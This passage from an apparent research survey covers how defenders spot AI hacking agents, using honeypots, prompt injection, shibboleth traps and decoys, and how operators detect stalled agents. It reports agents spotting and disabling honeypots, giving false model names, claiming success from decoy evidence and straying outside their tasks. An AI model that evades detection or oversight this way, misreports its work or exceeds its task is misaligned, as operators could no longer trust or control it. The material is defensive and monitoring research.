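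Typing rhythm might also reveal that someone is using a stolen password. In *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics*, Killourhy and Maxion (2009) had 51 people type the same password 400 times each. The best detector had an equal error rate of 9.6%, meaning that its threshold could be set so that it accepted 9.6% of impostors and rejected the real user equally often. A company that used it alone on every login would get far too many false alarms.

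Defenders can spot typing errors without timing data if the server records commands. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) recalls seeing very frustrated attackers working by hand and making typos. This is an anecdote, but it is consistent with the account of the red team that blamed its failures on mistyped commands. A person who pastes commands or runs a script may leave no typos or typing rhythm. Ordinary staff also type, so signs of typing are suspicious mainly on an account that normally only a program uses.

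People are also fairly slow. Tularosa participants without decoys typed an average of about 10,600 keystrokes during the task, including notes. Those without a warning took an average of 129 minutes to aim Metasploit, a popular attack toolkit, at a specific real machine. Long gaps in activity are therefore normal for a person and don't necessarily mean the person is stuck.

Working hours can offer another clue. FireEye's *APT28* (2014) found that a hacking group the company linked to Russia had compiled more than 89% of its malware samples between 8 am and 6 pm in the time zone that then covered Moscow. But these were the hours when programmers built the tools, and the group's operators may have worked different hours.

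None of these signs guarantees quick detection. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the organisation found the intruder itself, 26 days when an outsider alerted it, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

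These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. They also don't separate intruders who were stuck from those who were making progress. Many of the longest cases could easily involve intruders who had working credentials and no longer needed to guess anything.

### Why detectors do worse on live networks

Most of the studies of agents and human attackers used practice networks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) explain why good results there often don't carry over to real networks. They ask why organisations had put so few machine-learning anomaly detectors into use when researchers had published so many.

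They mainly argue that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble earlier examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector often has only ordinary traffic to learn from. That works in a closed world, where the training data cover nearly all possible harmless activity, but on a live network they don't.

Ordinary traffic varies enormously, even from one hour to the next. A detector may correctly flag unusual activity without showing whether it is an attack, a fault or a new program. Analysts must spend time on each false alarm, whereas a shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book. Researchers have few realistic records to test on, because organisations are reluctant to share their traffic. Attackers also change their behaviour when a detector starts catching them.

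This applies to stalls. On a company's network, a command that fails 50 times in a row could come from a backup program that still has last month's password. A detector that has no record of the backup program would flag the failures every night, and staff might soon ignore the alert.

Sommer and Paxson recommend giving a machine-learning intrusion detector a narrow task and making sure that people understand why it raises an alarm. Threshold Random Walk, which Paxson helped to create, is a good example of this approach, although it uses no machine learning. It models both scanners and harmless visitors, and an analyst can check an alarm by looking at the failed connections. A detector for one kind of stall, such as repeated attempts to take on another account's access rights, would be more likely to work than one that looks for anything odd.

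Later work has mostly reinforced the warning. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, such as training on unrepresentative data, and found at least three in every paper.

Language models may offer a partial answer, because they can read the records around an unusual event and suggest what it means. Hugging Face was using one to sort its security records when it noticed the intrusion in July 2026. But one success doesn't show how many harmless events the same system flags, which is what Sommer and Paxson would want to know.

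### Scanners, people and agents compared

The evidence on scanners, people and AI agents comes from different networks and tasks, so it supports only a rough comparison. In the table, "measured" means someone recorded the behaviour in at least one study or incident, and "presumed" means it is only a reasonable expectation.

| | Port scanner | Human intruder | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Measured: varies widely from one scanner to another | Measured: about 10,600 keystrokes in a one-day exercise | Measured: from under two commands a minute to several requests a second |
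| Variety | Measured: low; 82% of the suspected scanners flagged at the larger Berkeley laboratory made only failed web connections | Measured: high; red-teamers used very different tools and techniques for similar aims | Measured: mixed; one model opened all 20 attacks in much the same way, but agents in the AISI test kept changing their methods |
| Reaction to failure | Presumed: moves on to the next address | Measured: mixed; some people retry, while others slow down or suspect a trap | Measured: mixed; agents repeated a mistake in 66.7% of failed runs in one study, while others gave up or left the task |
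| Working hours | Presumed: any hour | Presumed: mostly the working day in the intruder's time zone | Measured: active through a weekend at Hugging Face |

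## Can a defender tell that the intruder is an AI agent?

People, scanners and AI agents can all produce long runs of failures, so a defender who notices one still doesn't know which of them caused it. Some researchers have tried to identify AI agents with honeypots, because the defender controls everything an intruder reads there. Reworr and Volkov introduced one of the first in late 2024 and describe it in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025).

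They started with Cowrie, a free program that imitates a Linux machine with an SSH login, and added hidden instructions to its welcome message, some of its files and the output of common commands. In one, they wrote that the server had a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. This technique is called prompt injection. Someone places text where a model will read it as data, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction.

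Answering a question like that rules out a simple bot but not a person, so the honeypot also measured response times. In earlier tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone could not identify an agent, because most ordinary bots also replied in under 1.7 seconds.

Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. The true number of agents may be lower, because in one session the intruder followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which Reworr and Volkov thought pointed to a person. With so few agents to find, a detector that wrongly flagged one attempt in 100,000 would have raised about 81 false alarms.

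The timing test is less reliable than it used to be. The looping agent in *PenTest2.0* left about 36 seconds between commands, so the test would probably have misclassified it as human.

Newer agents also recognise the hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a well-known injection in 30 runs with five models, asking each agent to post the name of its model to a web address. The agents posted to the address 27 times but never gave the right name, sending blank messages, placeholders or a false name that the injection had suggested. In all 21 runs that the researchers analysed for suspicion, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 it concluded that the machine was a trap.

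An injection can still reveal an agent's presence, because a simple bot probably wouldn't post anything. But the injection also warns the agent, which may then warn the person who launched it.

### Decoys that make an agent identify itself

Pasquini and colleagues use a less obvious method they call a shibboleth trap, after a biblical story in which people gave away their origins by how they pronounced "shibboleth". The defender asks the intruder for revealing information as an ordinary condition of getting something valuable.

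One trap is a server that appears to hold the keys for updating software at electricity substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, and works like this:

1. The agent tries to open a session. The server refuses until the agent names the model it runs on, and rejects placeholders and the names of retired models.
2. The agent asks for the keys. The server first requests a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the update.
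3. The agent writes all three, and the server releases the keys.

The trap looks like office bureaucracy to an agent. It obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs in the comparison with prompt injection.

The paper gives a formula for how well an interaction, or "gate", separates attackers:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))], averaged over pairs c ≠ c′

Here c and c′ are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(A_c) is the set of probabilities for what c will enter at gate g. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. E is the average over all pairs.

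Suppose one agent enters "admin" in a login form 70% of the time and "root" the other 30%, while a second agent enters "admin" 40% of the time and "root" 60%. The total variation distance between them is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If both agents are equally likely to visit, a defender who sees one login can identify the agent with at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. If the agents never entered the same name, the distance would be 1 and one login would be enough to tell them apart.

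Nobody can calculate δ exactly for real agents, so Pasquini and colleagues had an AI judge try to tell recorded attacks apart. Another agent then used the results to improve the trap.

In tests of 15 models, the names that agents declared were enough to identify the model in 84–90% of runs, depending on the trap, although agents gave at least one false name in nearly a third of runs. One agent, running on Grok 4.6, sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names or spellings and gave its true name only once. The researchers therefore accept the first properly formed name that isn't on their list of common false ones.

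When an agent gives no usable name, a program compares its writing with samples from known models by counting short sequences of characters. From writing alone, the program identified the right model in 36–54% of runs, compared with about 7% for a random guess among 15 models. Using both names and writing raised this to 90–92% on the two traps that collected writing. The combined method did about as well on harnesses or tasks missing from the writing samples.

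Another trap identifies the intruder's harness. The Hermes Agent harness shows the model only the first six and last four characters of certain keys and tokens. If an intruder tries to log in with a credential shortened in exactly this way and fails, the defender can infer that it uses Hermes Agent. The trap also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether the harness sends several requests at once.

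This trap identified the right harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the results for Claude Code can't fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

### When an agent hides its name

Pasquini and colleagues also told agents running on six models to give a false name when asked what they were. The agents gave the assigned name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, but that of the writing comparison fell only from 81% to 77%.

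A simple rule recovered most of the loss, raising overall accuracy from 8% to 79%. The defender accepts a declared name only if it belongs to a model whose writing is already on file, and otherwise relies on the writing. But the test favoured this rule, because all three false names belonged to models that were not on file. If an agent falsely claimed to be one of the models on file, the defender would believe it. The agents were also not told to disguise their writing style.

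Every visitor in these experiments was an AI agent, which is a more basic limit. The 90% therefore measures how well a defender can tell which model is attacking when the attacker is already known to be a model. It doesn't show how often the method would mistake a person for a model. A simple script would be unlikely to write a convincing risk assessment, but a person could write one, or ask a chatbot to.

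### Does the reaction to failure give an agent away?

Most attackers run commands, though many will never write a risk assessment. Pasquini and colleagues describe Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay that identifies a model's family from the shell commands its agent runs on a honeypot. Trace identified the correct family in 98% of sessions.

The conditions were very favourable. Trace had to choose between seven models, one from each family, which all attacked the same puzzle-like target, and the test sessions came from the same mix as the training sessions. It would presumably have given a new model or a person one of the seven labels too. Repeated commands may have been among the clues, but the 98% result doesn't show how much they contributed.

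*AgentTrace* (2026), a separate method despite the similar name, identifies an agent's model from how the agent repairs errors. An experimenter causes the errors by telling the agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call. The owner of an attacked system can't give the agent such instructions, but a decoy can cause errors in other ways. Some shibboleth traps reject the first few connection attempts whatever they contain, partly to see how the agent responds. The writing comparison uses only text, however, and not that response.

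*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tries to link attacks that come from the same source. Its features include an agent's tool use, error recovery, timing and prompt style. Tool use and prompt style give the strongest score, while timing is not always informative. The method needs records of prompts and tool calls, so it suits a company that hosts agents better than one under attack.

Timing may be more useful on websites. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browsing agent from its actions and their timing, across 14 models, but it assumes the website already knows the visitor is automated. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also uses details of the encrypted connection and web requests, which might identify an agent before it fails at anything. In coding tasks, *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that ten agents were identifiable by their working habits,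 but a target sees only part of an agent's activity.

Security staff use looser descriptions. The security company LimaCharlie says on its blog that an agent works at machine speed with irregular pauses and changes direction when its first approach fails. This description fits some agents, but not one that keeps repeating a failed command. A person who runs scripts and stops to read the results could produce much the same pattern.

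A visitor's reactions to failure can help identify it as an AI agent, but the evidence that a stall alone can do so is weak. Where agents have to write prose, their wording is much more informative. Repeated failures are probably more useful to a defender as a reason to look closely at a visitor than as proof that it is an agent.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The firmest identifications of AI agents in real attacks have come from evidence on the attackers' side. In one campaign that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, used them to determine that the attacker was running a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent. Such files are much stronger evidence than speed or repeated errors, but a defender can't count on an attacker exposing them.

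Anthropic likewise identified its own model in the espionage campaign from its own records, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither identification depended on a target recognising a stall.

Pasquini and colleagues have also put a few shibboleth traps on the internet. One recorded an apparent attack by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in a harness called DeepSeek Harness. The researchers had tested neither, so they would have had no writing samples to compare and probably identified both from names the agent declared. An attacker could have faked those names. The result is still encouraging, because a defender can't collect samples from every new model in advance.

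### Why a stall inside a decoy is better evidence

A decoy has no legitimate users, so a defender watching one can't mistake a failing backup program for an intruder. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that this spares the defender from searching for malicious activity among many harmless records.

A defender running a decoy also knows whether the intruder is making progress. On a live server, fifty failed commands might be the start of a successful attack, as the failures at Hugging Face were. In a well-isolated decoy, nothing the intruder finds leads to a real system, so every action there is wasted effort. The defender can therefore recognise a stall even when the intruder never repeats a command.

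Defenders can't use a decoy on the open internet to prove that a visitor is an AI agent. Reworr and Volkov found eight suspected agents among more than eight million attempts, most of which presumably came from ordinary bots. A visitor that spends an hour following invented clues in a sensible order is much more likely to be an agent, since a fixed script would have trouble adapting to them.

### What agents do with false answers

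*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on causing a stall. The researchers ran agents on five models against a practice online shop with real security weaknesses. They paired runs that had the same model, task and limits. In one run of each pair, a program between the agent and the shop changed some of the shop's answers.

One weakness allowed SQL injection, in which a visitor enters database commands where the site expects ordinary text. When an agent used it to log in, the program replaced the successful result with a message that the email or password was invalid. When an agent used it in a product search, the program returned an empty list.

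The false answers added a median of 14 actions. The median increase in repeats of earlier actions, calculated separately, was 9. The number of actions rose in 64 of the 75 pairs. Agents proved and correctly reported the weakness in 44% of ordinary runs, but in none of the runs with false answers. In 56 of those 75 runs, the agent tried none of the alternatives the researchers had listed in advance, such as a different kind of injection. In the other 19, the agent tried at least one alternative but never recovered the proof.

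Two other deceptions had almost no effect on activity. One changed the apparent owner of another customer's shopping basket in only the first two relevant answers, and the other removed a scrambled password from a login token in only the first. The SQL injection answers, however, were false every time, so the experiment can't show whether agents stalled because of the type of evidence or because the false answers never stopped.

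A defender can see the extra requests because each one reaches the server. But the program had to detect an SQL injection before it could give a false answer at the right moment, and a defender who can detect the injection could block the request. The deception is more useful for wasting the attacker's time and watching what it tries next.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) ran the whole interaction inside a decoy. They had language models imitate 16 web services and gave each attacking agent a specific goal, such as deleting a database table. The agents could not achieve these goals because no real service existed behind the responses.

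Agents sent these decoys an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for simple rule-based decoys. This gave the defender a longer record of the agent's methods, and the attacker spent about 3.5 times as much on its model as the defender did. Some of the extra requests probably came from the decoys' better disguise rather than the agents' greater persistence, because the agents were allowed to leave if they suspected a honeypot and they recognised the simple decoys far more often.

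Vero and colleagues also told the decoys to convince the agent that the service was impossible to hack. The average number of requests rose to 101.9, so the agents did not simply believe the decoy and leave. But the share of agents that recognised a honeypot rose from 24% to 45%. A decoy that keeps an agent busy for longer may give it more chances to notice something wrong.

### Leading an agent away from the real system

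Wasting an attacker's time is more valuable if it protects something. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) placed a decoy beside 15 vulnerable web applications and advertised it where a penetration tester would look. When an agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents its contents. The file might contain the address of an internal database and an account to use there, both leading deeper into the decoy. A separate program records everything the model invents, so the agent gets the same answer if it checks again.

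The researchers ran agents on four models against every application, for a total of 60 pairs of model and application. Each pair had three attempts of up to 200 tool calls.

| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Pairs in which the agent exploited the real application |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 29 of 60 |
| Fixed false clues | Not measured | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19 of 60 |
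| HoneyLLMd, an earlier decoy run by a language model | 28.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 0 of 60 |

The agents often failed without detecting it. Of 724 claims to have completed the task, 648 relied on evidence from the decoy. The defender had therefore stalled agents that were reporting success. An agent stalled this way may never loop or give up, so even its own operator could miss the problem.

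The fixed clues didn't prevent any exploits. The agents ignored six of the 13 because the clues didn't fit what they were trying to do, and abandoned five more after one or two checks. Agents can drop an unpromising lead quickly, despite the fixation seen in other transcripts, and it took a steady supply of new and consistent evidence to hold their attention.

None of the attacks succeeded, which is impressive, but that result depends on the limits of the test. About half of the agents' calls still went somewhere other than the decoy, many of them to the real application, so some attacks might have succeeded with more calls or more attempts.

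*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) uses an agent's persistence to capture evidence about the attacker. The decoy is a web address that ordinary visitors have no reason to open. At first, it shows only weak signs of a vulnerability. If the agent keeps probing and refines its attack, the decoy shows stronger signs and eventually returns a false message that the agent needs an API key to continue. In this case, an API key is the secret code that gives a customer access to the model behind the agent. Some agents found their own key and sent it.

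This happened in 9 of 48 runs, all with CAI or PentestAgent, two of the eight harnesses. A working key would be excellent evidence of an AI agent, and the company that issued it could probably trace the account.

The decoy also reduced successful attacks on the real application from 46 of 48 runs to 38. Most of this reduction came from the same two harnesses, where successes fell from 11 of 12 to 5. In the other six, successes fell from 35 of 36 to 33. In three of those six, the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key. A fourth, Strix, ran its tools in a compartment without access to the key, so the agent could not have sent it even if it had believed the decoy.

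Fixed decoys may also stop an agent outright. SecurityBrief UK reports that Tracebit is working on decoy text designed to trigger a model's refusal to do harmful things. If it works, the defender ends the attack but loses the chance to watch it. A model with weak safeguards might carry on.

### Agents that look for decoys

All of this depends on the agent failing to recognise the decoy. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested how much a little knowledge helps by comparing an ordinary prompt with one that also explained the known signs of each decoy. Three models attacked networks containing Cowrie and two decoys that imitate industrial equipment, Conpot and GasPot.

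Agents identified 19% of the honeypots with the ordinary prompt and 97% with the added explanation. Agents given the explanation mistook the real service for a honeypot 0.7% of the time. Both groups came across the signs about equally often, so those with the ordinary prompt had the evidence but did not interpret it as deception.

An agent that recognises a decoy can disable it instead of leaving. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that one malformed message could disable the decoy Conpot while its network ports still appeared open. Conpot recorded nothing about the failure. A defender who saw the activity stop after such an attack might wrongly think the agent had given up.

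These are popular, public programs, and many owners leave their default settings unchanged. In an older study that Bridges and colleagues cite, researchers used just 20 patterns to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. A decoy that a company builds for its own network should be harder to recognise.

The AgentSnare results support this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used Rouxii as the attacker, with GPT-5.4 as its model. Rouxii spent 39.6% of its calls on the decoy, slightly more than the 37.7% for an ordinary agent with the same model. It exploited none of the 15 real applications, compared with three when there was no defence. However, a smaller share of its completion claims relied on decoy evidence (77.6%, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary agent). Rouxii had information about the signs of older honeypots but not those of AgentSnare, so a harder test would give the attacker a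 description of AgentSnare.

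## Can an agent's operator use stalls as a warning sign?

Unlike the owner of an attacked system, an operator can read the agent's trajectory, and several harnesses already check it for loops while the agent runs. Developers added these checks mainly to stop agents from wasting time and money. The checks could also help with safety if a stall is a good enough reason to look at what an agent is doing.

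### How loop detectors work

The coding harness OpenHands has a well-documented detector. According to OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, it is on by default, examines everything since the user's last message and flags five patterns:

- The agent takes the same action and gets the same result at least four times.
- The same action leads to an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without hearing from the user or making progress.
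- The agent alternates between two actions, with the same two results, for at least six cycles.
- The agent keeps getting errors because its context is full.

The table traces the first rule through an invented run, in which an agent is trying to fix a program.

| Step | Action | Result | Identical steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run all the tests | Two tests fail | 1 |
| 2 | Run all the tests | Two tests fail | 2 |
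| 3 | Run one of the failing tests | One test fails | 1 |
| 4 | Run all the tests | Two tests fail | 1 |
| 5 | Run all the tests | Two tests fail | 2 |
| 6 | Run all the tests | Two tests fail | 3 |
| 7 | Run all the tests | Two tests fail | 4, so the detector flags the run |

The agent learned almost nothing from step 3, but it was a different action, so the count restarted. Without that step, the detector would have flagged the run at step 4. An agent that changes its command slightly every time, like the one that spent six cycles on Bob, would never trigger this rule.

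The detector also compares the thoughts the agent writes alongside its actions. Under the documented rules, two identical commands don't match if the agent explains them in different words, so the detector can miss a loop.

Another gap appears when a model requests several actions at once. CLFutureX, a contributor to OpenHands, proposed a new rule because the existing ones are written for one result per action and can miss loops of such batches. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, counts repeats by turn. Under the rules in its *doom loop detection*, five identical calls in one turn count as one, because a repeat counts only if the model received the result before making the same call again.

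Another agent program, OpenClaw, allows more repeats before it intervenes. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a default threshold of 10 repeats for a warning and 20 for a block, and the block applies only if the results are also identical. These checks are off unless the user turns them on because, according to OpenClaw, the best models rarely need them. A narrower check, on by default, stops the run if the agent makes the same call three times with the same result just after the harness has compacted the agent's memory, when a loop caused by forgetting is likely to appear.

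Exact matching misses reworded loops, so Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, also uses a language model to check whether the agent is stuck. SandyTao520 (2026) explains in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* that this check had flagged legitimate work, such as adding a header to many files. This happened because the model's input contained only the recent turns, without the user's request for repetitive work. The fix added that request to the input, instructed the model to compare details such as file names, and moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40.

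A detector can also ignore the actions and look at whether anything has changed. *TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through the states of the agent's environment. Returning to an earlier state is a cycle, which may be useful if the agent then tries something new. It becomes a loop only when the agent immediately repeats the same cycle. The loop ratio is

LR = actions spent repeating a cycle / all actions

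Suppose an agent opens a folder, goes back, opens the same folder and goes back again. The last two of its four actions repeat the first two, so LR = 2/4 = 50%. If it had opened a different folder the second time, LR would be 0. LR works well in small test worlds such as Sudoku, where a program can tell whether two states are the same. This is much harder to tell on a company's network.

For agents that search for information, a detector can count what each step adds. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded new web addresses and extracted facts, and treated a series of steps that added little as a sign of stagnation. They combined this with warnings for repeated actions, alternation and runs of tool errors.

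### How accurate are the warnings?

Li and colleagues tested their warnings on 165 research questions. The counts below show how often a warning coincided with failure. Some are calculated from the paper's totals.

| | At least one warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Run failed or gave no usable answer | 56 | 11 |
| Run gave a usable answer | 27 | 71 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 56/83, or 67%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is 56/67, or 84%. The false positive rate is 27/98, or 28%. This last figure may make the detector look slightly worse than it is, because a usable answer could still be wrong. When Li and colleagues had a model grade 30 of the usable answers, it judged only 12 correct.

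A detector trained on examples can do better. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge from an agent's last few thoughts and actions whether the agent was stuck. It achieved 91.0% precision and 92.0% recall, measured against labels from a larger language model. The researchers had discarded cases where the larger model's repeated judgements disagreed, so these figures measure how well the small model imitates the larger one, mostly on the clearer cases.

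Predicting that a run will fail is harder than recognising a loop. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor on the outcomes of past runs and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 10% of successful ones. The monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. In one 20-step run, an agent trying to restore picture messages on a customer's phone kept repeating repairs without changing the network mode, which was the problem. The monitor raised its first alarm at step 13. Two simpler detectors also caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended, leaving little opportunity to intervene.

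These rates may not hold when the operator changes the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn only from healthy runs and flag departures from them. In the sets of real runs that contained loops, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops. But when Dubey calibrated it on one small model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, its AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the new model raised the AUC to 0.885. An operator would therefore need new examples of healthy runs after each change of model, and probably after other large changes.

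*Doomed from the Start* (2026), which studies when to abandon a failing run, points out that the risk of wrongly stopping a good run accumulates if a monitor re-evaluates the agent every round. If each check independently stopped 2% of good runs, 20 checks would stop 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third of them. Checks on the same run aren't fully independent, so the real loss would be smaller, but the false positive rate for one check is still a poor estimate of the rate for a whole run.

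### Stuck is not the same as misbehaving

All these detectors look for agents that are stuck or failing. They don't look for misbehaviour, meaning an agent knowingly going outside its permitted task.

*Cyber-Agent-Flow* (Acosta, Nazim and colleagues) describes an agent that was stuck for long periods while doing what it was told. In a practice penetration test, it repeated identical network scans and retried similar exploits without learning from the failures. It took about 50 minutes to reach a stage that a language model estimated should have taken 11. It then completed the task. A loop detector could have correctly flagged the agent several times during this run, but none of those alarms would have been evidence of bad intent.

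Success doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Huang, Hu and colleagues checked 359 runs in which agents served an online shop's customers. In 21 of the 265 successful runs, the agent broke at least one of five rules about using the shop's tools. These were breaches of company procedure, not attacks, but a monitor trained only to predict failure wouldn't be designed to flag them.

The number of honest agents makes the problem much worse. Suppose an operator runs one million agents, 100 of which misbehave, and a stall flag fires on 60% of the misbehaving runs and 12% of the others. These figures are invented, although 12% is close to the share of runs with exact loops that Seah and colleagues found in the less loop-prone of their two models.

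Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged run is misbehaving. If M means misbehaviour and F means that the flag fires, then

P(M | F) = P(F | M) P(M) / [P(F | M) P(M) + P(F | not M) P(not M)]

= (0.6 × 0.0001) / (0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.12 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0005

Counted by run, the flag raises 60 true alarms and about 120,000 false ones. A flagged run therefore has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of involving a misbehaving agent, even though the flag is five times as likely to fire on a misbehaving agent as on any other.

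Suppose the operator adds a second signal, such as a login with a planted password that no task requires. If it fires on 50% of misbehaving runs and 0.05% of other runs (these rates are also invented), it is 1,000 times more likely to fire on a misbehaving run.

| Runs selected | Misbehaving | Not misbehaving | Chance of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stall flag | 60 | about 120,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
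| Second signal | 50 | about 500 | about 1 in 11 |
| Both | 30 | about 60 | about 1 in 3 |

The second signal contributes more than the stall flag. Requiring both raises the chance that a flagged run is misbehaving from about 9% to 33%, but misses 20 of the 50 misbehaving runs that the second signal finds alone. An operator with time to investigate all 550 runs flagged by the second signal would do better to use it alone.

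The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether an agent is misbehaving. That may well be false, because an honest agent that is stuck with a broken tool might try odd workarounds. If the second signal fired five times as often on honest stalled runs as on honest runs in general, about 300 of its 500 false alarms would fall on stalled runs. With 30 true alarms, the chance that a run with both signals involved misbehaviour would be about 9% instead of 33%, no better than with the second signal alone.

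### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. He imagined a small office whose computers produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that each affected ten records. If ten records count as one event, two of the 100,000 daily events are intrusions.

If two of about 100,000 events a day are intrusions, even a detector that catches both needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. That rate produces one false alarm a day. At 1 in 1,000, which most people would think very accurate, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are correct. Improving the detection rate barely changes that percentage, because most alarms are false.

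Axelsson's figures were assumptions, and an AI operator's base rate could be much higher or lower than 1 in 10,000. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents went outside the task in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, about 31% of alerts from the same hypothetical stall flag would be correct. The test is a poor guide to everyday use, but it suggests that a stall warrants a much faster response in a hacking evaluation than in a spreadsheet task.

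### What a stall alarm is good for

If the detector works, most of the agents behind the 120,000 false alarms really are stuck, so the operator has a good reason to act even though they aren't misbehaving. A stall flag is therefore much more useful for triggering an easy, harmless response, such as a pause or a second look, than for triggering an accusation.

One useful response to a stall is to check whether the task is solvable. The operator can test whether the files exist and the tools respond, and see whether other agents stall at the same point. If ten out of ten do, the problem is more likely to be the task than the agents. The operator's own software may even be at fault, as with the endless loops that *When Agents Do Not Stop* found in 47 projects. Impossible tasks featured heavily in the July 2026 incidents, so finding them early could remove a cause of misbehaviour as well as save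 money.

Warnings often come early enough for an operator to act. Li and colleagues found that in failed runs that triggered a warning, agents used an average of 58% of their tokens after the first warning. The researchers then tried responding to warnings in ten tasks, for example by telling the agent to vary its searches. Eight runs produced usable answers, but there was only one failed run with a warning to compare with the earlier runs, so the trial can't show how much the response helped.

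Dubey provides better evidence. Restarting a flagged agent from the last step at which it had gathered facts recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. The agents used small models, and Dubey had deliberately caused most of the failures in the wider study, so stronger agents with naturally occurring failures might benefit less.

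Wei and colleagues handed control to a stronger model when the agent stalled, and also had that model check the agent's work at important stages. On desktop tasks, a small model alone succeeded 43.3% of the time and a large one 60.1%. The combination reached 58.2% at well under half the large model's cost.

That is a sensible way to finish more tasks, but it could be unsafe. If the permitted route is closed, a stronger model may be better at finding one that isn't permitted. Telling a stuck agent to try something different could have the same effect. None of these studies measured whether their interventions made agents more likely to stray outside the task, so an operator should probably check that the task is possible before encouraging the agent to improvise.

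An alarm is also useless unless an effective response follows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used AI tools to label 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the trajectory already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure. In about a third of the 95 runs, the fault was detected but the response did not remove it. The sample overstates how often responses fail, because it excludes runs that recovered after a warning. Still, it shows that detection alone is often not enough.

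### Would anyone keep reading the alerts?

Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 120,000 flagged runs in the invented example would take 10,000 hours, or about 167 hours for each misbehaving agent among them. Few people would stay alert for that long. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most of their operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

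The operator can avoid this by having software respond to stall alarms first. The software can pause the run, check the task, and pass the alarm to a person only if a second signal appears. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related compromise for ordinary intrusion alarms, with waiting-time policies that avoid both acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting is safer if the agent can't act in the meantime, which is a good reason to pause it first.

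Automatic pauses can also cause problems. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a study of early warnings in conversations and agent runs, notes that false alerts lead to unnecessary interventions. It measures whether alerts are correct and early, but not whether acting on them helps. A pause of a few seconds hardly matters when an agent is sorting files, but it might matter when an agent is keeping a website online, so operators would need different rules for different work.

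### Is the monitoring too expensive?

Loop counters need almost no computation, and Dubey's monitor takes less than a millisecond per step. Language models that read the trajectory need more. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, had a model check an agent every two steps and offer guidance if it was looping or drifting. This added about 11% computing overhead and reduced repetition by 52–62% on tasks prone to loops. On more structured tasks, it had no effect or made the results worse. These figures are rough because the main experiment had only six tasks and three runs per condition.

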